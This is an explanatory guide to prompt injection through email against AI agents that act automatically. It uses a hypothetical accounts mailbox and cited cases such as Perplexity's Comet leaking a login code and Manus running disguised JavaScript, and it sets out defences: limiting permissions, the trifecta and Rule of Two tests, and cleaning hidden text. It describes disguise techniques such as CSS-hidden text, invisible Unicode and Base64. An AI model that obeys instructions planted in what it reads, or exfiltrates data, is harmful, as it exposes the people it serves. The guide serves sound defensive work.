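# Prompt Injection Through Email-Reading AI Agents That Act Automatically

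## How an email can take over an agent that reads it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker places text where the model will read it, and the text leads the model to do something the software's owner never asked for. Email is an easy route because anyone who knows an address can write to it, and many email programs now pass incoming messages to a model that summarises, sorts or answers them. If the model's output also triggers actions, such as sending a reply or opening a file, a stranger's message can trigger them too.

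### The parts of an email agent

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text the model predicts from is called its context window. For an email assistant, this usually contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), then the user's request, then the emails.

A language model produces only text. To let it send mail, a developer describes functions to it, and the model can then write a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those functions, such as "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. Ordinary software reads the request and runs the function. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions this way and software carries them out, usually in a loop. In that loop, the software adds the result of each action to the model's context window before the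 model chooses the next one.

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of email agents in real use, divides such an agent into three parts. The model interprets the request and picks the next step. A layer of middleware assembles the prompt, defines the tools and routes the tool calls. The email service stores the messages and performs the operations. Because the model has no direct access to the mailbox, every action first passes through ordinary code, which can block it.

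They write what the model has to go on at step *t* as a set of four things:

$$C_t = \langle P_{sys}, I_u, M_t, \Omega \rangle$$

Here $P_{sys}$ is the system prompt, $I_u$ is the user's current instruction, $M_t$ is the mailbox content the agent has retrieved so far, and $\Omega$ is the set of available tools. The model uses all of these to choose a mailbox operation, a refusal or a plain text answer. The attacker in the study knows only the victim's email address. They have no password and no access to the server or the victim's computer, and they cannot alter the system prompt or the user's request. They control one message in $M_t$. The attack can succeed because the model chooses its action based on all of $C_t$, which includes $M_t$.

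### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

SQL injection is a similar, older problem. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its programmer builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can extend the command, and the database will run the extension, which may delete a table or hand over its contents. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which they send the command with a placeholder for the name and supply the name separately. The database then cannot interpret the name as a command, whatever characters the visitor typed.

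A language model has no such placeholder. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, Technical Director for Platforms Research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why security staff should stop treating the two attacks as alike. He points out that a database engine carries out instructions but stores data or uses it in a query, whereas a language model doesn't separate the two and only predicts the next token. The owner's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as tokens, and both influence the prediction.

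Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that mark its role as system, user or model, and train the model to give those tags weight. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions planted in an email, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer a text's role partly from its style, and that attacks succeeded more often when a model's internal state more strongly assigned the attacker's words to the wrong role.

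People first hoped for a parameterised prompt, an interface with one field for the instructions and others for data. The programmer Simon Willison wished for one in 2022. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, already had a model with separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but a reader pointed out to him that injections placed in the input still worked. By April 2023, Willison had concluded in an update to *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that the idea was extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to implement on the current architecture of language models.

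Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is risky because a team used to fixing SQL injection will look for an equivalent fix and trust a product that claims to be one. David C thinks it's very possible that prompt injection will never be eliminated the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. He suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix the classical kind, but he argues that with a language model they can only make confusion less likely and limit its consequences. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong component for it. When the system calls tools, he considers the worst case to be whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

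This is an expert's unproven judgement about current models, but OpenAI, which has every reason to want a fix, holds much the same view. In October 2025 its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injection as "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement that Willison reproduced. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against it "challenging".

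### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, had instructions to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the translation task and write something else, and the model followed it. The next day Willison proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, because in both cases a program joins untrusted text to trusted commands. A pseudonymous Twitter user had already used the phrase on 13 May, as Willison (2025) acknowledged, but Willison's post spread it.

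Goodside's example is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the person typing into the application. The first public victims came within days. A recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work, and strangers soon got it to make absurd threats and repeat its own instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into content that the model will read later while working for somebody else. The attacker never uses the application. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The short definition in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* also describes a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who misleads the model through the conversation's context.

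Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person writing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4, and sorted the possible harms into six groups: gathering private information, fraud, intrusion into other systems, malware, manipulated content and loss of service. Email is their main example of active delivery, in which the attacker sends the text straight to the victim's assistant instead of waiting for a search to find it. They also anticipated automated attacks on assistants that can read mail, access personal data and send mail, as well as emails that spread by making one assistant write to the next. They observed that the attacker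 may not need to script the steps, since a model given only a goal can often work out how to reach it.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce output it was trained or instructed to refuse. People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which prompted Willison (2024) to write a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. Willison defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model itself, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that requires joining untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt. Usage still varies, and Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's list for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection.

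A prompt injection doesn't have to contain a jailbreak. In a November 2023 post, collected in the series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison described an assistant called Marvin whose owner asks it to summarise her five latest emails. One of them asks Marvin to forward all her mail to a certain address and then delete it. An email assistant is supposed to forward and delete mail, and Marvin would have been right to comply if its owner had asked. The request is wrong only because of who made it, so a filter that searches for forbidden content would find nothing.

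A jailbreak can happen without an injection. A user alone with a chatbot might invent a scenario in which the model has no restrictions, or pretend to switch on a "developer mode", to get an answer it would otherwise refuse. Greshake and colleagues describe both tricks as common soon after ChatGPT's release. No third party is involved, and no application has mixed text from different people. An attacker can also combine the two by emailing a jailbreak to someone else's assistant. *Jailbroken output* is a convenient term for what the model produces under a jailbreak or an injected instruction, since both pose the same problem for the software that receives the output.

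### Mara's mailbox

Mara keeps the accounts for a firm that receives 1,000 emails a day. She cannot read them all, so she uses a browser extension that sends the text of her webmail to a language model, the reading model, and shows her a summary. The summary also goes to a second program, the acting agent, which can search mail, send mail and open files. The agent carries out any "action item" in the summary, so that routine requests get done without her. One morning she receives an invoice from a company she has never dealt with. The message contains a passage, disguised so that she will not notice it, that asks the recipient to forward the firm's latest bank statement to an outside address.

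The first stage is delivery, when the mail server accepts the message and puts it in Mara's inbox. The sender needs only her address, which the firm probably prints on its invoices, and a message that looks enough like ordinary business to pass the spam filter. An accounts mailbox has to accept invoices from strangers, and a sender whose first message achieves nothing can try again.

At the reading stage, the extension copies the message into the reading model's context window, next to the instruction to summarise. For the attack to succeed, the disguised passage must survive the copying, and the model must then treat the stranger's text as an instruction.

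How often models make this mistake depends heavily on how the attacker words the injection. Wu and colleagues found that standard injections, which simply tell the agent to drop its task and do something else, succeeded in between 4.58% and 8.13% of attempts. Such text openly conflicts with the system prompt and the user's request, and it makes the attacker's goal obvious. Their own attack, designed for email, succeeded in 353 of 480 controlled trials, or 73.54%. They also tested it on 63 real email applications and hijacked every one, with fewer than two attempts on average before the first success. They notified 67 vendors, and 22 formally acknowledged the risk.

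*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a milder-looking example, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025. The email read like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting, with a short list of action items, but one part of it led ChatGPT to collect an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside site. In testing, this worked half the time with one particular request from the user. Neither study gives the odds for Mara's reading model, but both make it unwise to design her system as though the odds were close to zero.

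The reading model then writes its summary, and for the attack to continue, the stranger's request has to appear there as a task. The summary need not contain anything false. "The sender asks for a copy of the bank statement" and "Forward the bank statement to this address" differ by only a few words, but the second leaves out who is asking. A model can turn the first into the second just by writing tidy action items, without a jailbreak or a dramatic change in behaviour. Mara might catch the line if she read the summary closely, but a summary of 1,000 emails gives her many lines to check.

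At the hand-over, the extension passes the summary to the acting agent. The attacker does nothing at this stage; the failure comes from the design. The summary comes from a tool that Mara chose, so the acting agent treats everything in it as coming from Mara. The line about the bank statement has no provenance label (a record of which source a piece of data came from), so the stranger's untrusted words reach the agent looking like an instruction from Mara.

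In the last stage, the acting agent searches the mailbox for the statement, opens the file and writes a tool call to send it. Each step is technically valid because the address is well formed, the file exists and the agent has permission for each function. The statement leaves the firm only if there is no semantic check to test whether sending it fits anything Mara asked for. Such a check is hard to apply because her standing order covers almost any request. Stuckey gave "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed" as an example of a broad instruction that is riskier than a narrow one, and the acting agent runs on roughly that instruction. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a similar outcome in EchoLeak, a flaw catalogued in 2025, in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant exfiltrate files (send private data to someone who should not have it).

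The harm to Mara's firm requires two failures. The email has to mislead the reading model, and the acting agent has to carry out the result unchecked. OpenAI similarly distinguishes a source, which is a way for the attacker to influence the system, from a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. If only the first failure occurs, Mara gets a bad line in a summary, which could still do damage if she acted on it but moves no file on its own. If only the second occurs, her setup is reckless but happens to be processing honest requests. Since nobody can promise that a model will never be misled, preventing the second failure matters a great deal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the authority an agent still has after an attacker has redirected its model as the decisive backstop. Mara's acting agent has the authority to search her mail, open the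 firm's files and write to anyone in the world.

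## Listing what the agent can read, reach and do

The first step in securing Mara's system is to list everything her agent has authority over. Each later defence protects particular entries on that list, so anything left off will go undefended. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security staff, defines an agent's reachable surface as everything it could read, change or send data to, and its effective blast radius as the damage it could still do with all the controls working.

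### Drawing up the list

1. **Sources of text.** Write down everything that can enter a model's context window, and beside each item, who can put words there. Mara's list has message bodies, subject lines, sender names and other headers, attachments, calendar invitations, web pages behind links, and any notes the assistant saved in earlier sessions. If a stranger can write to a source, the source is untrusted.
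2. **Stores of private data.** Include the ones nobody means the agent to use. Besides the mailbox and the firm's files, Mara's browser is probably logged in to a bank and a payroll service.
3. **Actions.** List these by function, because one mail connector may be able to read, send, forward and delete. Add every action that sends data out as a side effect. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click, since each can carry stolen data to an attacker.
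4. **Hand-overs.** Mark each point where one component passes text to another, and what the receiver does with it. Mara's list has the emails going to the reading model, the summary going to the acting agent, and the tool results returning to that agent. If a stranger's words went into a piece of text, the text stays untrusted after the hand-over, however neatly a model has rewritten it.

People most often go wrong on the first step, by trusting a source because it is in their own account. Whoever sends a calendar invitation writes its title and description. Mara's sent-mail folder includes quoted messages from strangers she replied to. Saved memory is worse, because an assistant that stores a line from a hostile email will read it again later, when the email is no longer in view. OpenAI lists this as context and memory poisoning, and advises companies to isolate and review whatever persists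 between tasks.

The usual mistake when listing an agent's tools is to include only those in daily use. A developer may try a plugin, replace it with a better one and leave the old one connected, so the model can still call it.

OpenAI also recommends finding the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must decide independently. For Mara's agent, that outcome is emailing the firm's bank statement to a stranger.

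### Two tests for a dangerous combination

Mara can find the dangerous combinations in a long list with a test Willison proposed. It has three conditions: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that meets all three. When researchers reported such thefts from commercial products, the vendors mostly responded by blocking the channel that let the data out.

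The test applies to the whole system, even if its parts come from different suppliers. Willison worries about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to language models, because it encourages users to combine tools freely. Tools that are each harmless alone can be dangerous together, and no vendor is then in a position to fix the problem. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub met all three conditions by itself.

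Willison's test covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens it. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a message or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent should not run on its own and should at least have a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule is meant to apply until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

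Here is how Mara's two components come out.

| | Untrusted content (A) | Private data (B) | Sending out or changing things (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading model | Yes: strangers' emails | Yes: the rest of the mailbox | Only if its summary can load images or show links |
| Acting agent | Yes: through the summary | Yes: mail and files | Yes: email to any address |

The acting agent fails both tests. A designer is likely to put "no" in its first cell by mistake, because strangers' text reaches the agent only through the summary, and the agent would then pass. Meta counts properties per session and treats a fresh context window as a new session, which could encourage the same mistake. The acting agent starts with a fresh context window, but the extension first fills it with text that a stranger may have shaped.

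Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), welcomed the rule, mainly because property C covers harms other than theft. He then added an objection to the post. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", though an agent with no private data can still do damage. For example, if Mara's agent could not open files or search mail, a stranger who already knew a customer's address could still try to make it write to that customer in the firm's name, with new bank details for the next payment.

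Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, the older security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Meta also warns that a design satisfying the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

### Taking permissions away one at a time

If Mara stops the agent from opening files, it can no longer read the bank statement, but it can still search her mailbox and send the text of any emails it finds.

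Removing mailbox search as well leaves the agent with only the summary. The summary holds much less private data, but a summary of 1,000 business emails will contain prices, names and disputes that outsiders would like to see. An attacker could also still forge the letter to the customer.

Removing the agent's ability to send email helps more than either of those changes, because the agent can no longer email the statement out or write to customers in Mara's name. An injected email can still put a false line in the summary. Data can also leak if the extension's display loads images from outside addresses, so Mara has to block those images too.

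She could instead keep every tool and give the models mail only from known senders. Meta suggests this as one way to make its example email assistant comply with the rule. The restriction would block the invoice from the unknown company, but also every legitimate invoice from a new supplier. An attack could still get through if a known sender's account is hijacked or a known sender forwards a stranger's text.

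The fault in Mara's design is generally called excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the open-source security community's list of the main risks in language model applications, traces it to three causes. Excessive functionality means a tool includes functions the job doesn't need. Excessive permissions means the account or credential behind the tool has more access than the job needs. Excessive autonomy means the system takes high-impact actions without anyone confirming them.

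OWASP describes an assistant much like Mara's, which only needs to summarise incoming mail but uses a plugin that can also send it. The developer can choose a plugin that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with a read-only credential, or have the user review each draft and press "send". If the plugin has no send function but its credential allows full access, a bug or a second tool using that credential could still send mail. A read-only credential prevents this because the mail service rejects any request to send from the model or plugin. OWASP therefore advises developers to enforce authorisation in the systems that carry out the actions, rather than let a language model decide what is allowed.

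An hourly limit on how many messages the agent may send won't prevent the first theft, but it gives someone time to notice before many more happen.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency has since risen from sixth place to third on the list, in the 2026 edition. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk for which expert judgement most clearly matches the record of real incidents. Zenity supports the project and has an interest in the subject, but the 2026 edition drew on thousands of incidents, whereas earlier rankings relied more on opinion.

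Least privilege has a limit: a permission can specify which vendors an agent may pay and how much, but it can't easily specify why. OpenAI illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Nobody asked it to sign a contract, though the vendor and the amount may both be within its permissions.

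### What a browser extension adds

Mara's extension runs in the browser where she is logged in to everything else. The browser's same-origin policy normally stops a script from one origin from reading data that belongs to another. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, roughly one website. A news page, for example, can't read the webmail in the next tab.

A browser agent can read and act in the accounts its user is logged in to, because it works on the user's behalf. In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the browser maker Brave, described an attack on Comet, a competing browser with a built-in assistant made by the AI company Perplexity. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant followed the instructions without any further action from the user. It looked up the user's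 email address on their Perplexity account page, triggered a login code, read the code in the user's logged-in Gmail, and posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

The instructions came from a web page and the data left through a public comment, so neither the attacker nor the agent had to send an email. An inventory limited to Mara's mail tools would have missed both routes. When the agent runs as a browser extension, the list of sources has to include every page she might open while it is active, and the list of places it can send data has to include every site where it can fill in a form.

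Perplexity's first fix, two days after the report, was incomplete. A later version appeared to work, but after publishing, Brave found that it was incomplete too. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported another flaw in Comet and one in a second browser, Fellou. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a comment on the August finding, Willison (2025) strongly expects that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension is "fatally flawed" and can't be built safely. Brave evidently disagrees, since it is developing such a feature itself. It recommends keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and giving it as few permissions as possible.

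Comet was one product. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which the security firm published in January 2026, covers several, though it doesn't name them because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The firm divides the system into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the individual websites the user visits, and the wider internet. It then classifies the ways in which data wrongly crosses between them:

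- Untrusted text enters the conversation.
- Private data from a website enters the conversation.
- Data from the conversation changes something on a website, for example by logging the user in to an account.
- Data from the conversation leaves for the wider internet.

With the first crossing alone, the testers could plant false statements in the agents' answers. With the first and fourth, they could extract the contents of the chat. With the first, second and fourth, they could also take data from other sites where the user was logged in, because the agents automatically reused the user's cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. Restricting the agents to approved sites did not reliably stop the leaks, because data could still escape through domain name lookups or search queries.

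The case closest to Mara's began with a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent followed the sender's instructions and collected contact names or snippets of other messages, which it could send out through the Instagram chat itself. These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but without success rates we can't tell how often they would work.

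Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation. The agent could make requests freely while the list was empty, contact only the listed origin if there was one, and make no requests if there were two or more. This would have stopped the Comet attack, which needed several sites. It would do less for an agent that works only in webmail, because messages from thousands of strangers share the webmail's origin, and sending an email is a request to that same origin. The firm's quicker remedy is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This would protect Mara's bank and payroll, but it would also lock the agent out of her mailbox until she logged in to it in that browser.

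A malicious page can also bypass the language model. Chrome's site isolation gives each site its own process, so that a page that takes control of its process still can't reach the others. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions. In all nine, a trusted process runs the agent and exchanges internal messages with the processes that display pages. The paper assumes an attacker who has already used a memory bug in the browser to take over the process showing a malicious page, and who then forges internal messages from that process.

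Forged user instructions worked on eight of the nine products. A second attack, which read data the agent had stored, worked on all nine, and seven exposed the secret key to their model service. In one demonstration, an extension wrote a phishing email based on the victim's chat history and sent it from the victim's Gmail account.

WebPilot, which can only read and summarise pages, was the product that resisted forged instructions. It had no dangerous function for the attacker to call, although it still leaked its key and chat history. This result is direct evidence for least privilege, and WebPilot's makers had not prepared for the test.

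The attack is harder than sending an email because it requires a memory bug. Lee and colleagues used known bugs in an older version of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. However, they counted at least one bug of the necessary kind every two months on average from 2023 to 2025, and Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers run weeks or months behind on Chromium's security patches. An attacker would normally need a second bug to escape from the page's process, but the agent makes it unnecessary.

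Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary indirect injection, with no memory bug, on 100 web tasks. It succeeded in 89% of attempts against the browser BrowserOS and 52% against the extension Nanobrowser. These attacks asked the agent only to open a web address, and attempts at longer sequences of actions failed. The Comet attack succeeded with a long sequence, so the failures probably reflect these two products and the wording of the attacks more than agents in general.

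They then stopped page content from reaching the part of the agent that plans, and had a second model compare each proposed action with the plan and the user's request. Attack success fell to 0% in both BrowserOS and Nanobrowser. With the defence, BrowserOS's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 20% to 14%, while Nanobrowser's rose from 27% to 29%. The attackers had adapted their text to get past BrowserOS's existing protection but had not adapted it to the new defence, so these results don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

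### Choosing how much the agent may do

Mara has roughly four levels of mail permission to choose from.

| Permission | What an injected email could still achieve | What Mara gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | A false or slanted summary, and leaks through any images or links it displays | She writes every reply herself |
| Draft-only | The above, plus a harmful draft that she might send | She has to read each draft and send it |
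| Send to known contacts | The above, plus harmful messages to anyone on the list, without her seeing them | New suppliers wait for her |
| Full access | Anything the agent's tools and credentials allow | No convenience |

Letting the agent draft replies but not send them looks like the best option for an accounts office, since writing a reply usually takes longer than checking one. Before relying on this, Mara should find out whether her mail service offers a credential that permits drafting without sending. If it doesn't, only the plugin's code enforces the limit. Restricting the agent to sending to known contacts works only while it can't edit the contact list, and doesn't protect against a dishonest contact.

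OpenAI points out that approving each outgoing message controls what the agent sends but doesn't undo what it has read. If the agent has already pulled a sensitive file into its context, the contents may get out by another permitted route. Mara should therefore restrict what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

She also has to decide whether the agent acts only when she asks or starts work by itself. If it acts only on request, she loses the overnight processing that made the system attractive, but each task has a defined purpose, and the software can issue a credential that covers that task and soon expires, as OpenAI recommends. An agent that starts work by itself lets the sender of an email choose when it runs. Human approval, the usual safeguard, may also be disruptive or ineffective for a background process, as Meta concedes.

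Agents that act unprompted can also do harm with very few permissions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied assistants that volunteer recommendations. A seller who knew nothing about the user planted instructions in its own product's text, and the assistant then used the user's private notes to argue for that product. With GPT-5 as the assistant and six language models playing the users, the planted text made users more likely to accept the seller's option in all 18 combinations tested. The average gains in the three test environments were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. Real people may be harder to persuade than simulated ones. The assistant sent nothing out and the user always made the final choice, so even a read-only agent could steer Mara towards a supplier who had sent an email containing similar instructions.

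## Cleaning a message before the model reads it

Restricting permissions limits what Mara's agent can do after a stranger's email has misled it. The next defence acts earlier. When the extension copies the email into the reading model's context window, ordinary software can remove text that Mara would never see.

### One email, three versions

Obfuscation exploits differences between the versions of an email that Mara, her spam filter and the reading model each receive. An email usually carries its body twice, once as plain text and once as HTML, the markup language of web pages. The sender writes both, and they don't have to match. Mara sees the HTML as her mail program displays it. Her spam filter examines the source, the links and the sender's reputation. The model receives whatever text the extension extracts, and extraction software often discards the styling along with the HTML tags,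 so hidden and visible words look the same.

The security company Forcepoint measured one such difference in a test it published in August 2026. Its researchers sent a summariser an email whose invisible text told the model to ignore the visible message and summarise the hidden text, without mentioning either. As ReversingLabs reports, the model received 1,009 characters and the reader saw 537. The summaries contained only the false version, with no sign that the email held anything else. The only visible clue in the email was extra white space above the sign-off. Forcepoint tested a single summariser with no protections, so we can't infer how well commercial products would resist the attack.

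### How attackers disguise text

Styling is the simplest way to hide words from a person. CSS, the language that controls how HTML looks, can shrink text to size zero, match its colour to the background, move it off the screen or crop its box to nothing. Mara sees at most an odd gap, but the words stay in the source, where the model can read them. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) describes attackers combining several of these methods in one email, so that the text stays hidden if a security tool undoes one. HTML comments, which are notes for programmers, don't appear on screen either, but they reach the model only if the software passes it the raw source.

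Invisible characters can fool filters as well as people. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes zero-width characters, which take up no space. If an attacker puts one in the middle of a suspicious word, the word looks normal to a reader, but a filter searching for that exact word won't find it. A language model can usually still recognise the word from its pieces and the sentence around it.

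Unicode also has a little-used block of tag characters, which includes an invisible copy of each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. An attacker can write a whole message in these characters, a technique known as ASCII smuggling. The recipient sees nothing, but a model that receives the raw text may decode the message (Microsoft, 2026).

Look-alike letters work mainly against filters. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look identical but have different Unicode numbers, so a filter searching for the Latin spelling misses a word that contains the Cyrillic letter. Mara reads the word normally, and the model usually infers it from context.

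Base64 is a way of writing any data with 64 plain characters, and email uses it for attachments. A request written in Base64 looks like gibberish to Mara and contains none of the words a filter searches for. Training data contains so much Base64 that models can often decode short passages unaided, and an agent that can run code can decode long ones. Attackers can also write a program so convoluted that neither a person nor a filter can tell what it does, though it still runs normally. The model may recognise the style, or it may run the program to find out what it does.

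A filter that examines only text misses words in an image, but a model that accepts images can read them. Mara may see the words too, unless they are too faint, as in the "unseeable" injections that Brave reported in screenshots.

Custom fonts can reverse the deception, so that the assistant reads harmless text while the person sees a phishing message. KnowBe4's *Custom Fonts Can Trick AI Assistants Into Approving Phishing Sites* (2026) reports a warning from the security company LayerX that a web page's font can display different letters from those in the page's code.

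### The cleaning steps in order

1. **Parse the message.** Software splits the email into headers, plain-text body, HTML body and attachments, and undoes the encodings that email uses for transport. Each part then needs cleaning, including the sender's name, the subject and the file names. Researchers at Thales got instructions into OpenClaw, an open-source agent, through the metadata fields of message objects, according to Euro Security's *Prompt injections remain the Achilles' heel of autonomous AI agents*. OpenClaw's developers have since added countermeasures.
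2. **Keep only what a person would see.** One method deletes comments and any element whose styling hides it. The rules have to cover near misses, because attackers also use text that is almost the colour of the background. The other method draws the message as an image and reads the words back with optical character recognition (OCR). This copes with hidden text and custom fonts together, but it is slower and can misread a digit, which matters on an invoice. The software that draws the image must also not fetch pictures from the sender's server, or the sender will learn that the address is in use.
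3. **Normalise the characters.** Unicode defines a conversion called NFKC that turns variants, such as the full-width letters used in East Asian text, into their ordinary forms. It leaves Cyrillic letters alone, so finding look-alikes takes a separate table.
4. **Remove invisible characters.** This includes the tag block and the zero-width characters.
5. **Find encoded blocks.** Software can look for long unbroken runs of Base64 characters and for passages with a very unusual mix of symbols.
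6. **Decide what to do with each block.** The options are to drop it, quarantine the message, or decode the block and scan the result.

Filters should search the text only after steps 3 and 4. Microsoft says to "normalize before you match", because otherwise a single invisible character can hide a word from the search. It recommends the same cleaning for anything an AI assistant will read.

Each step also damages some legitimate mail. Marketing emails use hidden text to control the inbox preview line, as a reader commenting on a post by Kopriva noted, citing Disney+. Mara loses little if the software deletes that text. Character conversion is riskier for an accounts office. NFKC turns "½" into a 1, a fraction slash and a 2, so "5½ hours" on an invoice becomes "51⁄2 hours". The software should therefore take amounts and quantities from the original text. Replacing every Cyrillic look-alike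 would corrupt a Russian supplier's name, so it's safer to use the look-alike table for detection and leave the text unchanged.

Persian and several Indian scripts need zero-width characters to display correctly. Tag characters have one common legitimate use, in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. Microsoft discovered this when the first version of its search rule kept flagging harmless messages, all of which contained one of these emoji.

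The choice in step 6 depends on how much legitimate mail contains encoded blocks.

| Choice | What reaches the model | What it breaks in legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the block | The rest of the message | Long links and digital signatures stop working, and the summary may omit something that mattered |
| Quarantine the message | Nothing, until a person releases it | Genuine messages wait, and newsletters with long tracking codes can fill the queue |
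| Decode and scan | The decoded text, if the scan finds nothing wrong | Harmless technical text can set off the scanner, and processing takes longer |

Decoding and scanning preserves the most information, but it works only for encodings the scanner supports, and one encoded block can contain another. The decoded text must also go through the earlier steps again. In TecnoAndroid's *Phishing, le email nascoste ingannano anche gli assistenti AI*, the developer Apollo Raines says every supplier should strip hidden content, but he calls it an arms race in which each new encoding trick creates a new gap.

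Quarantine is probably Mara's best choice when a message has an encoded block in its visible body, since an invoice has no obvious need for one. Codes inside links are too common to justify quarantine, so the software can instead replace each link with the name of the site it leads to.

The software should also record what it removes, because silently deleting hidden text destroys the best evidence that the sender is dishonest. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's generative AI security project, told ReversingLabs that detecting arbitrary prompt injection is hard, but detecting deliberately hidden text is much easier. The software should quarantine an email like Forcepoint's, with almost half its text hidden, whatever the hidden text contains.

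### Mara's invoice before and after

The stranger might use styling to hide the request in the invoice and repeat it in the plain-text copy of the body, which Mara's mail program never displays.

| Part of the email | As it arrives | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | An invoice with an amount, a due date and payment details | Unchanged |
| Disguised passage in the HTML | A request to forward the firm's latest bank statement to an outside address, in tiny text the colour of the background | Gone, with a note in the log of how many characters the software removed |
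| Plain-text copy of the body | The invoice and the same request, with no styling to hide it | Gone, because the software keeps only the version Mara sees |
| Invisible characters | Several, splitting the name of the payment method | Gone, and the words are whole again |
| Attached PDF of the invoice | Visible text, and possibly hidden text | Held back until the software has cleaned it in the same way |

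Software that defaulted to the plain-text copy would have passed the whole request to the reading model, even though that copy looks safe because it has no styling.

### The Manus case

Cleaning has to finish before the message reaches any agent that can run code. In an October 2026 study of Manus, a general-purpose AI agent that users can connect to Gmail, the security research group Salt Labs described what can happen otherwise.

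The researchers first sent an email with a plain hidden instruction. Manus identified it as malicious and told the user. But in passages quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, Salt Labs says that Manus had started to follow the instruction instead of treating the email as data, and that a security mechanism interrupted it because the action looked dangerous.

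The protection therefore depended on recognising danger in time. The researchers tried several disguises, including Base64, and eventually succeeded with a rare way of writing JavaScript that uses very few different characters. Manus apparently tried only to decode the text and show what it contained, but text in this form is a program, and Manus decoded it by running it. The stranger's code ran on the server, inside the agent's working environment, and produced the output the researchers expected. Manus warned the user only after the code had run.

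Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it has been fixed. The case proves that a stranger's email could make Manus run code, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could have stolen that way, because the test program was harmless. It also covers only one product, and TechRadar's account gives no success rate.

An agent must therefore never decode and execute content taken from a message. Mara's cleaning software may turn Base64 back into text, because that only converts one string of characters into another. If the only way to find out what a passage means is to run it, the software should drop the passage or quarantine the message.

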